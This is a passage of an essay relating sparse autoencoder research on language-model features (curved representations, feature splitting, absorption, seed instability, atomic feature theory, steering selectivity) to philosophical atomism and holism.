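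Sparse autoencoders can reconstruct a curved shape quite accurately, even though each latent has only one direction. Bhalla and colleagues distinguish several ways this can happen, which the weekday circle can illustrate.

In capture, a fixed group of latents, no more than the shape has dimensions, reconstructs every point on the shape. Two latents are enough for the circle if their strengths are 1 + cos θ and 1 + sin θ, where θ is the day's angle, and a constant offset subtracts the 1 from each. Both latents are active every day. Their strengths are 1.62 and 1.78 on Tuesday, and 1.62 and 0.22 on Sunday. Neither latent stands for a day, and someone who studied the first alone would learn only that it is strongest on Mondays.

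In tiling, each latent covers one region of the shape. Bhalla and colleagues call this shattering when the regions barely overlap, as they would if seven latents each responded to one day of the week. They call it dilution when many latents overlap and no small group of them reconstructs the shape.

Neither capture nor shattering fits the monosemanticity assumption well. Latents that capture the circle have no simple labels, while shattering produces latents with simple labels that don't describe the circle.

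Bhalla and colleagues first tested autoencoders on artificial data that combined 48 known shapes four at a time, varying how many latents an autoencoder could use for each input. Capture worked best at about four latents, and allowing more produced dilution. Autoencoders trained on real activations did worse. For Llama, the researchers trained five types, with 32,768 or 65,536 latents each, and kept those that accounted for more than 85 per cent of the variation in the activations. The shapes were diluted, because their reconstruction kept improving long after the number of latents exceeded the number of dimensions each shape occupies. To represent calendar years, most autoencoders learned some latents for the last digit, which became active every ten years, and others for the decade. A researcher who read only labels such as "ends in 7" and "the 1960s" might not guess that the model arranges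 the years along a helix.

Researchers can recover some of the shapes afterwards by looking at which latents are active together. Bhalla and colleagues used the Ising model, which physicists developed for magnets, to estimate how strongly any two latents attract or exclude each other once the influence of the rest is removed. Latents that shatter a shape exclude each other strongly, so mutual exclusion is evidence that they belong to one concept, much as it is for Wittgenstein's colours. The method found the groups for colour, temperature and political bias, and one they had not been looking for, which tracks how uncertain a scientific measurement is. Bhalla and colleagues also tried similarity of direction, which Engels and colleagues had relied on, but it did not separate the groups. They regard all such grouping as a workaround until someone builds a tool that detects shapes directly.

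### Counting characters before a line break

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, traced a curved representation through an entire calculation. Many texts, such as old emails and court rulings, have lines of limited width. To predict where a line will end, a model has to compute how many characters the line contains, how many it can hold, and whether the next word will fit. In one example, the limit is 50 characters, the line has 42, and the next word is "aluminum", which needs ten with its space and full stop, so the model should start a new line. Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku does this reliably, although its input doesn't include character counts.

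Gurnee and colleagues found that the model represents the character count along a twisting curve, not a single direction, even though a linear readout after an early layer accounts for 98.5 per cent of the variation in the count. The curve lies mostly within six dimensions, which contain 95 per cent of the variation in the average activations for each count from 1 to 150. Ten latents cover the curve in overlapping ranges. One is active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65, so two or three are usually active at once. When the researchers removed the six dimensions, the model's predictions became much worse only where a line break came next. When they replaced the count with a different one, the model moved its line breaks to match.

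Placing the counts on a curve in six dimensions keeps neighbouring counts close but still distinguishable. If all 150 counts lay along one direction, either the largest would need enormous activations or neighbouring counts would be too close to tell apart. Giving each count its own dimension would use 150 dimensions when six are enough.

Representing the count and the line width as curves also lets the model compare them. An attention head selects which earlier position to draw information from by multiplying two vectors entry by entry and adding the products. If the count and the line width were single numbers, the result would be count × width, which keeps growing with the count and has no peak near the limit. Some heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku instead rotate one curve so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width, which makes the result largest when the line is nearly full. One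 such head would give similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters, so the model adds the outputs of several heads with different offsets.

The last step fits atomism much better. Near the end of the network, the number of remaining characters and the length of the next word lie in nearly perpendicular subspaces. The activation is the sum of the two, and a flat boundary separates cases where the word fits from cases where it doesn't. On real text, this boundary ranks a place with a line break above one without a break 91 per cent of the time.

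Gurnee and colleagues regard the ten latents and the curve as two descriptions of the same thing, and think both can be true. But the latents break one rotation into many separate interactions, which the researchers call a "complexity tax". Still, they found the curve only because they had used the latents to work out where to look. Their first attempt, with readouts and interventions alone, made little progress because they were testing for the wrong quantities. Analysis into parts was therefore useful, as Russell would have expected, even though the parts turned out to be pieces of a larger structure.

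Other models do not always count this way. *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* (2026) reports tests of two Gemma models and one Qwen model on tasks such as tracking how deeply a piece of code is indented. Tiled curves appeared where the model could compute the quantity from the current token. Where it had to combine information from several positions or extract the quantity from the meaning of the text, the representations had more dimensions or no coherent shape. The line-break curve is therefore good evidence that such shapes exist and matter, but not that every ordered quantity has one.

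### Larger atoms

None of these results forces an atomist to give up the idea that activations are sums. Engels and colleagues propose that an activation is a sum of many sparse features, each irreducible and with few dimensions, in subspaces that are nearly at right angles. Bhalla and colleagues use a similar model, which they call an additive mixture of manifolds:

x = f₁(m₁) + f₂(m₂) + …

Here x is the activation, each m is a point on one manifold, and each f maps that point into activation space. Only the few manifolds active for an input contribute to the sum. If every manifold is a straight ray from the origin, the formula reduces to the linear representation hypothesis.

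There is still little evidence for this model. Engels and colleagues call their evidence preliminary, and Bhalla and colleagues adopt the formula to make the problem precise, without claiming that real networks obey it. But the final step of the line-break calculation fits the model well, since the network adds two quantities that each have their own shape.

The reply works for Russell's atomism, since a circle can be one of the relatively simple units he accepted. The atomic facts change as Wittgenstein proposed in 1929. They become facts about where on a scale the activation lies, rather than facts such as "Tuesday is active", and so contain numbers. A day of the week then neither implies nor excludes a colour, although it excludes every other day. That is less independence than the *Tractatus* required, but more than Russell's weaker position required, since it allowed any two facts about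 the same thing to depend on each other.

The days of the week require larger atoms because they form a cycle, with Sunday next to both Saturday and Monday, and a single direction cannot represent a cycle. Exclusion alone would not have required them, since temperatures also exclude one another and a single direction represents them well.

Here the atomist does have to concede something to holism about both meaning and explanation. The label "Tuesday" correctly describes when a latent is active, but it omits that Tuesday lies between Monday and Wednesday, which the model needs to answer questions about days. Nor can we explain why a rotation turns Sunday into Monday without describing the circle. Both concessions are limited. Tuesday's position depends on six other days, whereas Bradley thought that nothing was fully intelligible apart from the whole of reality. The experiments do not support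 holism about existence, because a circle depends on its points at least as much as they depend on it.

A more serious worry is that an atomist can give this reply whenever two features turn out to depend on each other, by combining them into one larger feature. Russell could likewise always say that two dependent atoms had not really been atoms. If atomists kept combining features this way, the whole activation would become a single shape, which Bradley could accept.

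The definition given by Engels and colleagues limits when correlated features count as one. Rain and umbrellas often appear in the same texts, but many texts mention rain without umbrellas. Features for rain and umbrellas therefore count as a mixture of two features, however strongly they are correlated. Latitude and longitude are a harder case, because every place has both. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is purely statistical and does not involve interventions. We can use it to check whether two features occur separately in the texts a model reads, but they might still affect each other inside the network, and we could discover that only by changing one of them.

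## Whether the division into features has one correct result

Wittgenstein held in the *Tractatus* that every proposition has exactly one complete analysis. Russell accepted several analyses of the same sentence if they preserved the same truths. Interpretability researchers who speak of a network's "true features" are closer to Wittgenstein. They are right only if dividing features into further features ends somewhere, everyone who does it competently ends with the same list, and that list describes the network itself, not just the texts it processes or the method of division. Evidence for one of these conditions may not be evidence for the others. For example, researchers could all arrive at the same list because they used the same method or the same texts, even if the list doesn't describe the network.

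In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (its units do not divide into smaller ones). Much of the evidence from 2023 to early 2026 suggests that the dictionaries of sparse autoencoders have none of these properties. The best defence of a single correct list is also from 2026.

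### Latents that split and latents that combine

Bricken and colleagues found in 2023 that the latents they got depended on the size of the dictionary, meaning the number of latents it contained. One dictionary had a single latent for text in base64, a code that writes data as letters and digits. A larger dictionary had three instead: one for letters, one for digits and one for base64 that encodes ordinary text. Researchers call this feature splitting. Feature splitting is compatible with a single correct list of features, since the smaller dictionary may have been too small to hold the whole list.

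To find out what larger dictionaries add, Leask and colleagues trained eight autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, with between 768 and 98,304 latents, and inserted latents from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. If the reconstruction improves, the latent carries information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If it gets worse, the smaller dictionary already had the information, and the reconstruction now includes it twice. They found many latents of both kinds. For example, the dictionary with 1,536 latents has one for the phrase "make sure", which has no close match in the dictionary with 768. Where that latent is active, the smaller dictionary's error is 22 per cent higher than elsewhere, compared with 13 per cent for the larger one.

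Some latents in the large dictionaries resembled several latents of a smaller dictionary at once, as if training had combined features instead of dividing them. This is more troubling than the incompleteness of small dictionaries, which is to be expected. It can happen because the sparsity penalty can favour combined features. In Smith's example, a dictionary with an entry for each of the nine coloured shapes can describe a blue square with one active latent instead of two.

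If large dictionaries contain such compounds, we should be able to break them into parts. Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the directions of the 49,152 latents in a GPT-2 dictionary, treating each direction as if it were an activation. The second dictionary had only 2,304 entries, called meta-latents, and used about four of them to reconstruct each latent. A latent for Albert Einstein became a sum of meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German things, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. One for rugby included sports, words beginning with R, and Ireland. A language model given descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and of five candidate latents chose the right candidate 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent expected from guessing.

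Russell thought that an ordinary name such as "Socrates" is short for a description, and the Einstein latent seems to be similar. But these results do not show that analysis goes on forever, or even that it goes further inside GPT-2. The meta-latents account for only 55 per cent of the variation among the latents' directions. And since any vector is a sum of other vectors, decomposing a direction neatly does not show that the network built it from those parts. The experiment does show that a dictionary's large size does not guarantee that its entries are atomic. Leask and colleagues advise researchers to try several dictionary sizes and use the one that suits their task.

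### When a general latent stops firing

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues described a related problem, absorption, in *A is for Absorption* (2024). Suppose a dictionary has a latent for words beginning with L and another for the word "lion". Both should be active on "lion". In practice the general latent may be active on "lamp" and "lemon" but not on "lion", because the "lion" latent also encodes that the word begins with L.

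The sparsity penalty explains why. Let p be the direction for words beginning with L, and let c be a direction at right angles to it that distinguishes lions from other such words. The activation for "lion" is then p + c. Here are two ways to rebuild it:

| Directions in the dictionary | Strengths on "lion" | Active latents | Sum of strengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| p and c | 1 and 1 | 2 | 2 |
| p and (p + c)/√2 | 0 and 1.41 | 1 | 1.41 |

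Both reconstructions are perfect, but the second has a lower penalty, so training favours it. The latent for p keeps its label, which is right for nearly every word except "lion". Anyone who used this latent to detect p would miss exactly the cases for which the dictionary has a more specific latent. Absorption is therefore worse than splitting for someone who wants to rely on labels, because this kind of exception, unlike a split, is not visible in the dictionary.

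### The same data with different seeds

An autoencoder's size is a choice, so it may not be alarming that different sizes give different lists of features. Differences that come only from the random seed are more troubling. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, varying only the starting weights. They then matched the latents one to one to make the paired directions as similar as possible. They counted a latent as shared only if matching by encoder direction and matching by decoder direction gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

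By this standard, two autoencoders with 32,768 latents on the small language model Pythia 160M shared 42 per cent of them. Two with 131,072 latents on Llama 3 8B shared 30 per cent. Training more autoencoders only slowly increased the share of latents that had a partner. With nine autoencoders on Pythia, about 35 per cent of the latents in any one still had no partner in the other eight.

Many of the unshared latents looked meaningful. One responded to abbreviated names of countries in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its label predicted its behaviour well. Its assigned partner in the other dictionary responded to odd characters inside longer words. The overlap also shrank as dictionaries grew, so Paulo and Belrose concluded that autoencoders "seem to diverge, rather than converge" with scale. They recommend treating a dictionary as a useful way of dividing activation space,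 not as the list of features the model uses.

The evidence is stronger against the autoencoders than against the existence of a single correct list of features. Paulo and Belrose point out that the training objective has many local optima, solutions that no small change would improve. Training runs with different random seeds can therefore reach different solutions even if a third solution is better than both. Shared latents were also more common with the older method, which uses a ReLU and penalizes the sum of the latents' strengths, than with the newer one, which keeps only the k strongest latents.

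### Labels from random networks

Even agreement would not show that a list of features is correct, because a list could be stable and easy to label without describing anything the network had learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers, which left the models unable to predict text. Labels that a language model wrote for the autoencoders' latents still scored about as well as labels for the latents of trained models, especially at the larger sizes.

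The labels described structure in the text. The same word always enters a random network as the same vector, and random layers apparently preserve enough of this regularity for an autoencoder to find it. When Heap and colleagues gave each occurrence of a word a fresh random vector, the scores fell almost to chance. In trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider variety of words, which suggests more abstract features, while in random models they mostly responded to one word or a few. The usual score for labels does not detect this effect of training.

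Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the network unchanged but fixed the autoencoder's dictionary directions at random values and trained only its other parameters. In a milder version, the directions could move, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. On the language model Gemma 2 2B, the milder version nearly matched ordinary autoencoders, with labels that were right 88 per cent of the time compared with 90 per cent. It did as well as they did at editing facts, such as changing the model's answer about which country Paris is in to Japan without changing its answer about which language Parisians speak.

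That comparison is less damning than it sounds, because a direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to any direction at right angles to that point. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so training could change the "nearly random" latents substantially. With its directions frozen at their starting points, the autoencoder accounted for 58 per cent of the variation in the activations, compared with 85 per cent for a fully trained one, and it was clearly worse at editing. It could still match a trained autoencoder when the task was to find a single latent that indicates, say, the topic of a news story, because some of the 73,728 latents will fit by luck.

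Korznikov and colleagues also tested autoencoders on data with a known correct answer. They made artificial activations in 100 dimensions by adding together about 20 directions at a time from a list of 3,200, which served as the features. When all the features were equally common, three of the four types of autoencoder accounted for about two thirds of the variation but recovered almost none of the features, and one of these found only 3. The fourth type, which keeps exactly the k largest strengths for every input, found 99.9 per cent. When some features were much rarer than others, it found 43 per cent and the other three found 7 to 9 per cent, nearly all of them common features.

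These experiments undermine the usual evidence that autoencoders have found a network's features, which is good reconstructions and good labels. Korznikov and colleagues stress that they are criticizing how researchers evaluate the method, not the method itself. Their artificial data also weaken the argument from instability, because most autoencoders missed the correct list of features even though there was only one.

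### The atomic theory

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, accept that dictionaries vary and argue that one list lies behind them. They begin by assuming that the formula of the linear representation hypothesis holds exactly, with M directions of which at most K are active for any input. They add two conditions:

- Separation: no combination of up to 2K directions comes close to cancelling out. In symbols, ‖Av‖ ≥ γ‖v‖ for every list of weights v with at most 2K entries other than zero, where A holds the directions and γ is a fixed positive number.
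- Richness: any K features can be active together with no others, and their strengths vary so freely that no finite number of smaller subspaces contains all the combinations.

Separation guarantees that an activation determines its features. If two different lists of K strengths gave the same activation, their difference would have at most 2K nonzero entries, and the directions weighted by those entries would add up to zero, which the condition rules out. The three directions at 120 degrees in the earlier example meet the condition if only one feature is active at a time, but not if two can be, because all three directions add up to zero.

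Now suppose that someone proposes a rival list, with m directions and at most k active, that also reproduces every activation exactly and satisfies separation. The theorem places three limits on rivals:

- No rival has k smaller than K.
- A rival with m = M and k = K is the same list in a different order.
- A rival with m smaller than M needs k to be at least 2K, so for some input it uses at least twice as many features.

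The reason is easiest to see when K is 2. Activations that contain only features 1 and 2 fill part of a plane, and richness ensures that a rival with two active directions has a pair that spans the same plane. The same is true of features 1 and 3. These two planes meet only along the direction of feature 1, and the rival's two pairs can meet there only if they share that direction. Repeating the argument recovers every feature. The proof for smaller rivals takes more work. A computer has checked the proofs in the proof language Lean.

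Richness also rules out the rival list of nine coloured shapes, which looked attractive only because the example left out degrees. If red and square always have strength 1, a red square is a single point and one latent can represent it. But if redness and squareness vary independently, red squares cover part of a plane, and no single direction can reproduce them all.

The theorem depends on its assumptions, and Peng and colleagues acknowledge that a sceptic could read so strong a conclusion as evidence against them. The most doubtful assumption is richness, which requires that any K features can occur together. No feature may then exclude another, which is very nearly the independence that Wittgenstein gave up because colours exclude one another. Richness is plausible for whole texts, since an article can mention both Monday and Tuesday, but much less plausible for the activation at a single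 word. The theorem also allows rival decompositions with more directions than M and at least K of them active. An "atomic" feature is therefore one that belongs to the most economical description. It may still have parts, so it is simple only in Russell's relative sense.

### Testing the theory on smaller dictionaries

Nobody knows M, and it is probably far larger than any dictionary researchers have trained. Peng and colleagues therefore ask what an undersized dictionary would learn if the theory were true. They give the example of someone with a very small vocabulary who sees a tree beside a pavement every day. At first, a single word for a pavement with a tree would use up less of that vocabulary than two words. But describing a tree in a field would then take that word and another meaning "without the pavement", so separate words for "tree" and "pavement" soon become more useful.

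Their recovery principle makes this precise. Let pᵢ be the proportion of inputs in which atom i is active, and let T(m) be the sum of these proportions for all atoms rarer than the m-th most common. A dictionary of size m with close to the lowest possible error recovers atom i, approximately, whenever

pᵢ ≥ C × T(m)

where C does not depend on m or M. In other words, common atoms come first, and a larger dictionary adds rarer ones without giving up those it had. This holds only if each atom sometimes occurs without each of the others, and if the number of active latents is set correctly. The guarantee is also weak. If the proportions fall with the square of an atom's rank, it covers a number of atoms that grows like the square root of m, which is 64 for a dictionary of 4,096, give or take a constant factor.

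Peng and colleagues derived three predictions and tested them on two embedding models, one from Google's Gemini family and the other Nemotron, which is based on Llama. An embedding model turns a whole text into one vector, so that a search engine, for example, can compare texts. They trained autoencoders with between 512 and 131,072 latents on about 90 million texts.

- Many latents of a small dictionary should persist in every larger one. In dictionaries of 4,096, 73 per cent of the Gemini directions and 69 per cent of the Nemotron directions had a match in all five larger sizes.
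- Dictionaries from different data should share the features that are common in both. Across five collections of texts, pairs of dictionaries shared between 26 and 59 per cent of their directions. With principal component analysis the figure was never above 15 per cent, and usually about 1.
- Large enough dictionaries should contain both general features and specific ones. On the first letters of words, the locations of cities and the classification of species, latents matched the categories best at the two largest sizes, at every level from general to specific.

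The first result is hard to reconcile with the idea that dictionaries simply become finer as they grow. More common latents were also more likely to persist, as the theory implies. But the theory predicts only that "many" latents will persist, which could mean 70 per cent or 20. Persistence fell to 48 and 39 per cent for dictionaries of 32,768, although these had only two larger sizes to match. Principal component analysis is also a weak baseline, since its directions must all be at right angles to one another and depend heavily on the data.

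### Why general features come back

The third prediction is the most surprising, because splitting and absorption seem to show that general features disappear as dictionaries grow. Peng and colleagues explain this with "molecules", their term for latents that mix several atoms. Suppose the atoms are pet, dog and cat, and pet is active whenever dog or cat is. What an autoencoder learns depends on how many latents are available for these three atoms.

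With one latent, the best direction is mostly pet with a little dog and cat mixed in, and it is active for every pet. With two latents, the best directions are pet-plus-dog and pet-plus-cat, so each text needs only one active latent and neither latent responds to pets in general. With three, the autoencoder can learn pet, dog and cat separately, so one latent again responds to every pet.

This pattern appeared in the Gemini model for words that begin with "a". For each beginning, the table gives the proportion of words on which the most general "a" latent was active.

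| Latents in dictionary | ab- | ah- | ap- | as- |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 96% | 100% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 24% | 100% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 95% | 100% | 93% | 98% |

In the middle row, separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as" had each taken over part of the general latent's function, but they no longer did so in the largest dictionary.

Size may not be the real cause. The autoencoders with 512 and 2,048 latents could use 32 at a time, while the largest could use 128. When Peng and colleagues allowed the smaller ones 128 as well, the general latent no longer disappeared. This fits the "lion" example, where one combined latent is better than two separate ones only because active latents are scarce. Leask and colleagues' GPT-2 dictionaries grew 128-fold, but the average number of active latents rose only from 35 to 44. A defender of the atomic theory could therefore reply that the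 Einstein latent combined several features, which an autoencoder allowed more active latents would have separated.

Defenders of this reply need a way to tell when the number of active latents is right that does not depend on whether they like the results. Otherwise, they could blame every failure on the wrong number. Peng and colleagues mention one candidate from Chanin and Garriga-Alonso. Latents that share an atom point in similar directions, so similarity between latents is a sign that too few can be active. In the Gemini dictionaries, the median similarity between latents for different two-letter beginnings fell from 0.14 at 32,768 latents to 0.01 at 131,072.

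A larger gap is that all these tests used embedding models, which output a vector for each text and do no further computation with it. The tests are therefore evidence about how best to describe the vectors, but not about the units that a network computes with. Peng and colleagues propose testing the activations inside ordinary language models next.

### Unstable latents in a stable space

The best evidence on the effect of random seeds in an ordinary language model comes from Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, and measured how often a direction similar to each latent appeared in the other 95. The average was about 75 per cent, but few latents were near it. Roughly half reappeared in at least 95 per cent of the other autoencoders, and about a tenth in 5 per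 cent or fewer.

Stable latents tended to respond to phrases, grammatical roles and topics, and unstable ones to fragments of spelling, such as "Tro" at the start of a word. Removing stable latents from the reconstruction made GPT-2's predictions much worse, while removing four times as many unstable ones had little effect. Gerasimov and colleagues also repeated the experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights. Labels could still score well there, but almost none of the latents were stable. Stability can therefore distinguish a trained network from a random one when label scores do not. Together, these results give much more reason to think that stable latents belong to the network than that unstable ones do.

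The individual directions of unstable latents changed from seed to seed, but those from one dictionary lay in much the same region of activation space as those from another, so unstable latents are not pure noise. Similarly, two surveyors can map the same flat piece of ground with different axes, one using north and east and the other north-east and north-west. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the effect with artificial data in 32 dimensions, where 80 features pointed in all directions and 20 lay in a single plane. Their autoencoders recovered the 80 almost perfectly with every seed. They also recovered the plane, but not the 20 directions within it.

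In GPT-2 the region has far more dimensions than a plane. By a standard measure, the unstable directions spread over 450 to 500 of the layer's 768 dimensions, compared with about 620 for stable ones. Two sets of directions can more easily share a region that large. Gerasimov and colleagues accept that the mechanism may not explain every unstable latent. Curved representations, which different sets of latents can cover equally well, are another likely cause. Longer training did not eliminate the unstable latents, whose share levelled off at about 8 per cent.

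An average reappearance of 75 per cent seems to contradict the 30 per cent of Paulo and Belrose, but the two teams measured different dictionaries by different rules. Peng and colleagues also ran a check on seeds, which helps to show how much depends on size:

| Study | Model | Latents | Directions that must match | Share found again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | Gemini embedding | 512 | decoder | 92% |
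| Peng and colleagues | Gemini embedding | 4,096 | decoder | 87% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | 16,384 | decoder | about 75% |
| Peng and colleagues | Gemini embedding | 32,768 | decoder | 55% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia 160M | 32,768 | encoder and decoder | 42% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | 131,072 | encoder and decoder | 30% |

The share of latents with matches falls steadily as dictionaries grow, and a rule that requires both directions to match can only lower it. The models, layers and training texts also differ, so we can't say how much each factor contributes. Whether several latents can match the same partner seems not to matter. Gerasimov and colleagues allowed this, but when they switched to one-to-one pairs, almost exactly the same latents had matches.

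The decline with size is compatible with both views about atoms. Larger dictionaries could have more freedom to differ because there is no single list of atoms, or there could be a single list and the extra latents go to its rare atoms, for which the data provide fewer examples. A better test would follow the same common latents through dictionaries of increasing size, as Peng and colleagues did, but in a language model and with many seeds.

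### One division or several

Some philosophers think that the search for a single correct list of features is a mistake. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* points to the life sciences, where researchers study ecosystems, organisms, organs and cells without asking which is the true level. A neuroscientist can treat the firing of a neuron as a simple event, or explain it by the opening and closing of channels in the neuron's membrane. On this view, called explanatory pluralism, we should judge a division by how well it helps us understand, predict and change the network, and different purposes may call for different divisions. Feature splitting is then a problem only if we assume that there is one correct level of detail.

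Pluralism accounts well for feature splitting. A dictionary with one latent for pets and another with separate latents for dogs and cats are compatible, like a map of countries and a map of counties. Pluralism is less convincing when different random seeds produce different features, because two autoencoders that differ only in their starting weights do not serve different purposes. If only one of them has a latent for country names in legal citations, at least one of the dictionaries is incomplete or partly arbitrary.

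Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, offer a more demanding version. They agree that features are not a unique division of a network's activity, but they want researchers to treat the choice of unit as a hypothesis and test it against the levels above and below. In the prefrontal cortex, for example, scientists can still decode which task an animal is doing after excluding every neuron that responds selectively to the task, so single neurons cannot fully explain how the task is represented. If a unit changes from one random seed to the next, Hu and colleagues suggest looking for something more stable at a higher level, such as the subspaces of Gerasimov and colleagues. For the artificial data with 20 features in a plane, the more stable unit is the plane itself, because an autoencoder's list of directions within it is arbitrary.

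Pluralism also needs a limit on what counts as a division. Researchers often test an explanation by matching the variables of a proposed algorithm to parts of a network's activations, changing those parts, and checking that the output changes as the algorithm predicts. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter et al., 2025) proves, under fairly mild assumptions, that any network can be matched to any algorithm in this way if the mapping can be arbitrarily complicated. Researchers who use such a mapping can build the algorithm into the mapping itself and then appear to discover it in the network. The test is therefore informative only if the mapping has to be simple, for instance if each variable must match a direction. The linear representation hypothesis thus also serves as a rule about which explanations to allow, and researchers could have reason to keep that rule even where the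 hypothesis is not quite true.

Pluralism is compatible with both Russell's atomism and the plan to make a model safe by checking every feature. If there were two complete lists of features that people could understand, checking either would be enough. Completeness is the harder requirement. Korznikov and colleagues' autoencoders did worst on rare features, and a feature that matters for safety could well be rare.

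## Whether features can be changed one at a time

Even with a complete list of a network's features, researchers could not make the network safe by checking and adjusting each one separately if the effect of one feature depended on which others were present. This approach requires features to be independent, which could mean at least four things.

### Four kinds of independence

- Logical independence: neither feature's presence implies or excludes the other's, so every combination is possible.
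- Statistical independence: knowing whether one feature is present does not change the probability of the other.
- Geometric independence: the directions of the features are at right angles.
- Causal independence: changing one feature leaves the effects of the others as they were.

None of these guarantees the next. For example, rain and umbrellas are logically independent, but mentions of them can be statistically dependent. Suppose that out of 100 texts, 10 mention rain, 10 mention umbrellas and 6 mention both. If the mentions were statistically independent, we would expect only one text to contain both.

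Two features that are statistically independent in texts could still have overlapping directions in a network that uses superposition, because the angle between the directions depends on what the network has learned.

Right angles between feature directions do not guarantee causal independence either. Suppose two features have the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the next layer computes ReLU(z₁ + z₂ − 1), the formula that computed "and" in an earlier example. Raising z₁ from 0 to 1 has no effect if z₂ is 0, but raises the output by 1 if z₂ is 1.

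Conversely, features can be causally independent without being at right angles. If two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.5, the linear readout for the first feature is z₁ + 0.5z₂. Raising z₂ by 1 adds 0.5 to this readout whatever z₁ is, so the two effects are additive. But a researcher who wanted to change only the second feature would also change the readout for the first. Changing features one at a time therefore also requires selectivity, meaning that a change to one feature affects only the concept it stands for.

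### Dividing the credit between causes

If effects add up, we can say how much each part contributed, but otherwise there may be no answer. The table shows what happens when we set a and b to 1 and then remove each in turn by setting it to 0.

| Output | With both | Lost without a | Lost without b | Sum of shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2a + 3b | 5 | 2 (40%) | 3 (60%) | 100% |
| ab | 1 | 1 (100%) | 1 (100%) | 200% |
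| the larger of a and b | 1 | 0 (0%) | 0 (0%) | 0% |

Each part seems responsible for everything in the second row and for nothing in the third. The biologist Richard Lewontin made this argument in *The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes* (1974), against attempts to calculate how much of a human trait is due to genes and how much to environment. If two men lay bricks for a wall, we can measure their contributions by counting the bricks each one laid. But if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, Lewontin thought it absurd to compare their contributions by the volumes of mortar and brick.

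Statistics about variation do not solve the problem, because they depend on the population. If the output is the product of a and b, then a explains all the variation in a population where b is always 1, and none where b is always 0. Similarly, the average effect of steering a feature may depend on which texts the researchers chose.

We could still assign shares that add up to 100 per cent by using a method the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953, which adds the parts in every possible order and averages what each one contributes. For ab, whichever part comes first contributes 0 and the other contributes 1, so each gets a half. When the output is the larger of a and b, the first contributes 1 and the other 0, so each gets a half again. Shapley's method divides a reward fairly, but its shares are a poor guide to what an intervention will do, because they are the same in both cases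 even though removing one part reduces the output to 0 in the first case and doesn't change it in the second.

Herbert Simon, an economist and computer scientist, described a middle position between atomism and holism in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). He called a system nearly decomposable if the interactions between its parts are weak, though not negligible, compared with those inside each part. One of his examples was a building with well-insulated rooms, each containing several cubicles with thin partitions. Temperatures even out within a room in hours but take days to even out between rooms. We can therefore study one room over a short period without considering the others, and over a longer period we need only their average temperatures.

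In the arithmetic above, 2a + 3b + 0.1ab would be nearly decomposable. With both parts present the output is 5.1, and removing each in turn lowers it by 2.1 and 3.1, so the two losses add up to 102 per cent of the output. Since near-decomposability comes in degrees, researchers can try to measure how close a network comes to it. But just as weak links between the rooms of the building eventually bring them all to the same temperature, weak interactions between features can accumulate over a network's dozens of layers.

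Simon expected complex systems in nature to be nearly decomposable, because systems built from stable parts can evolve faster. His reasoning does not obviously apply to neural networks, since training adjusts all of a network's weights together.

### Steering four concepts

Most steering studies measure only the concept being steered, so they cannot detect side effects on other concepts. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, measured several concepts at once. They wrote a grammar that generates sentences and labels each one for voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). For example, "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings" is active, present, positive and about science. The researchers trained several types of sparse autoencoder on the activations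 that 382,459 of these sentences produced in the language models Pythia 70M and Gemma 2 2B. In some versions of the data, they made science sentences positive more often than would happen by chance.

By the usual measures, the autoencoders separated the concepts well. Most latents helped predict only one concept, although predicting a concept as well as possible generally took about ten latents. Mueller and colleagues therefore expected steering to be selective too.

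To test this, they found the latent that correlated best with each value of each concept, such as "past" or "science", and set it to five times its highest normal strength. They then used linear readouts at the final layer to measure how the log-odds of every value changed. The log-odds of a probability p are the logarithm of p/(1 − p), so log-odds of 0 mean a probability of 50 per cent.

The selectivity score divides the change in the intended value by the total change in all the values of the other three concepts. Average scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.84, depending on the model, the type of autoencoder and the data. At 0.25, the seven to nine unrelated values together moved four times as much as the intended one, so each moved about half as much as the intended one on average. That is still too much for a researcher who wants to change only the tense of a sentence. The best latents scored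 up to 1.29, so a few concepts were easier to isolate.

Mueller and colleagues also looked for interactions between latents. They steered two latents separately, added the changes, and compared the sum with the change from steering both together. For science and for positive sentiment, the sum predicted at least 98 per cent of the variation in the joint effect, even when the two concepts were strongly correlated in the data.

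Additivity without selectivity may seem puzzling, but a small example with invented numbers shows how they come apart. Suppose that two latents change the log-odds as follows:

| Steering | Science | Positive sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| Latent S | +3 | +1 |
| Latent P | +1 | +2 |
| Both | +4 | +3 |

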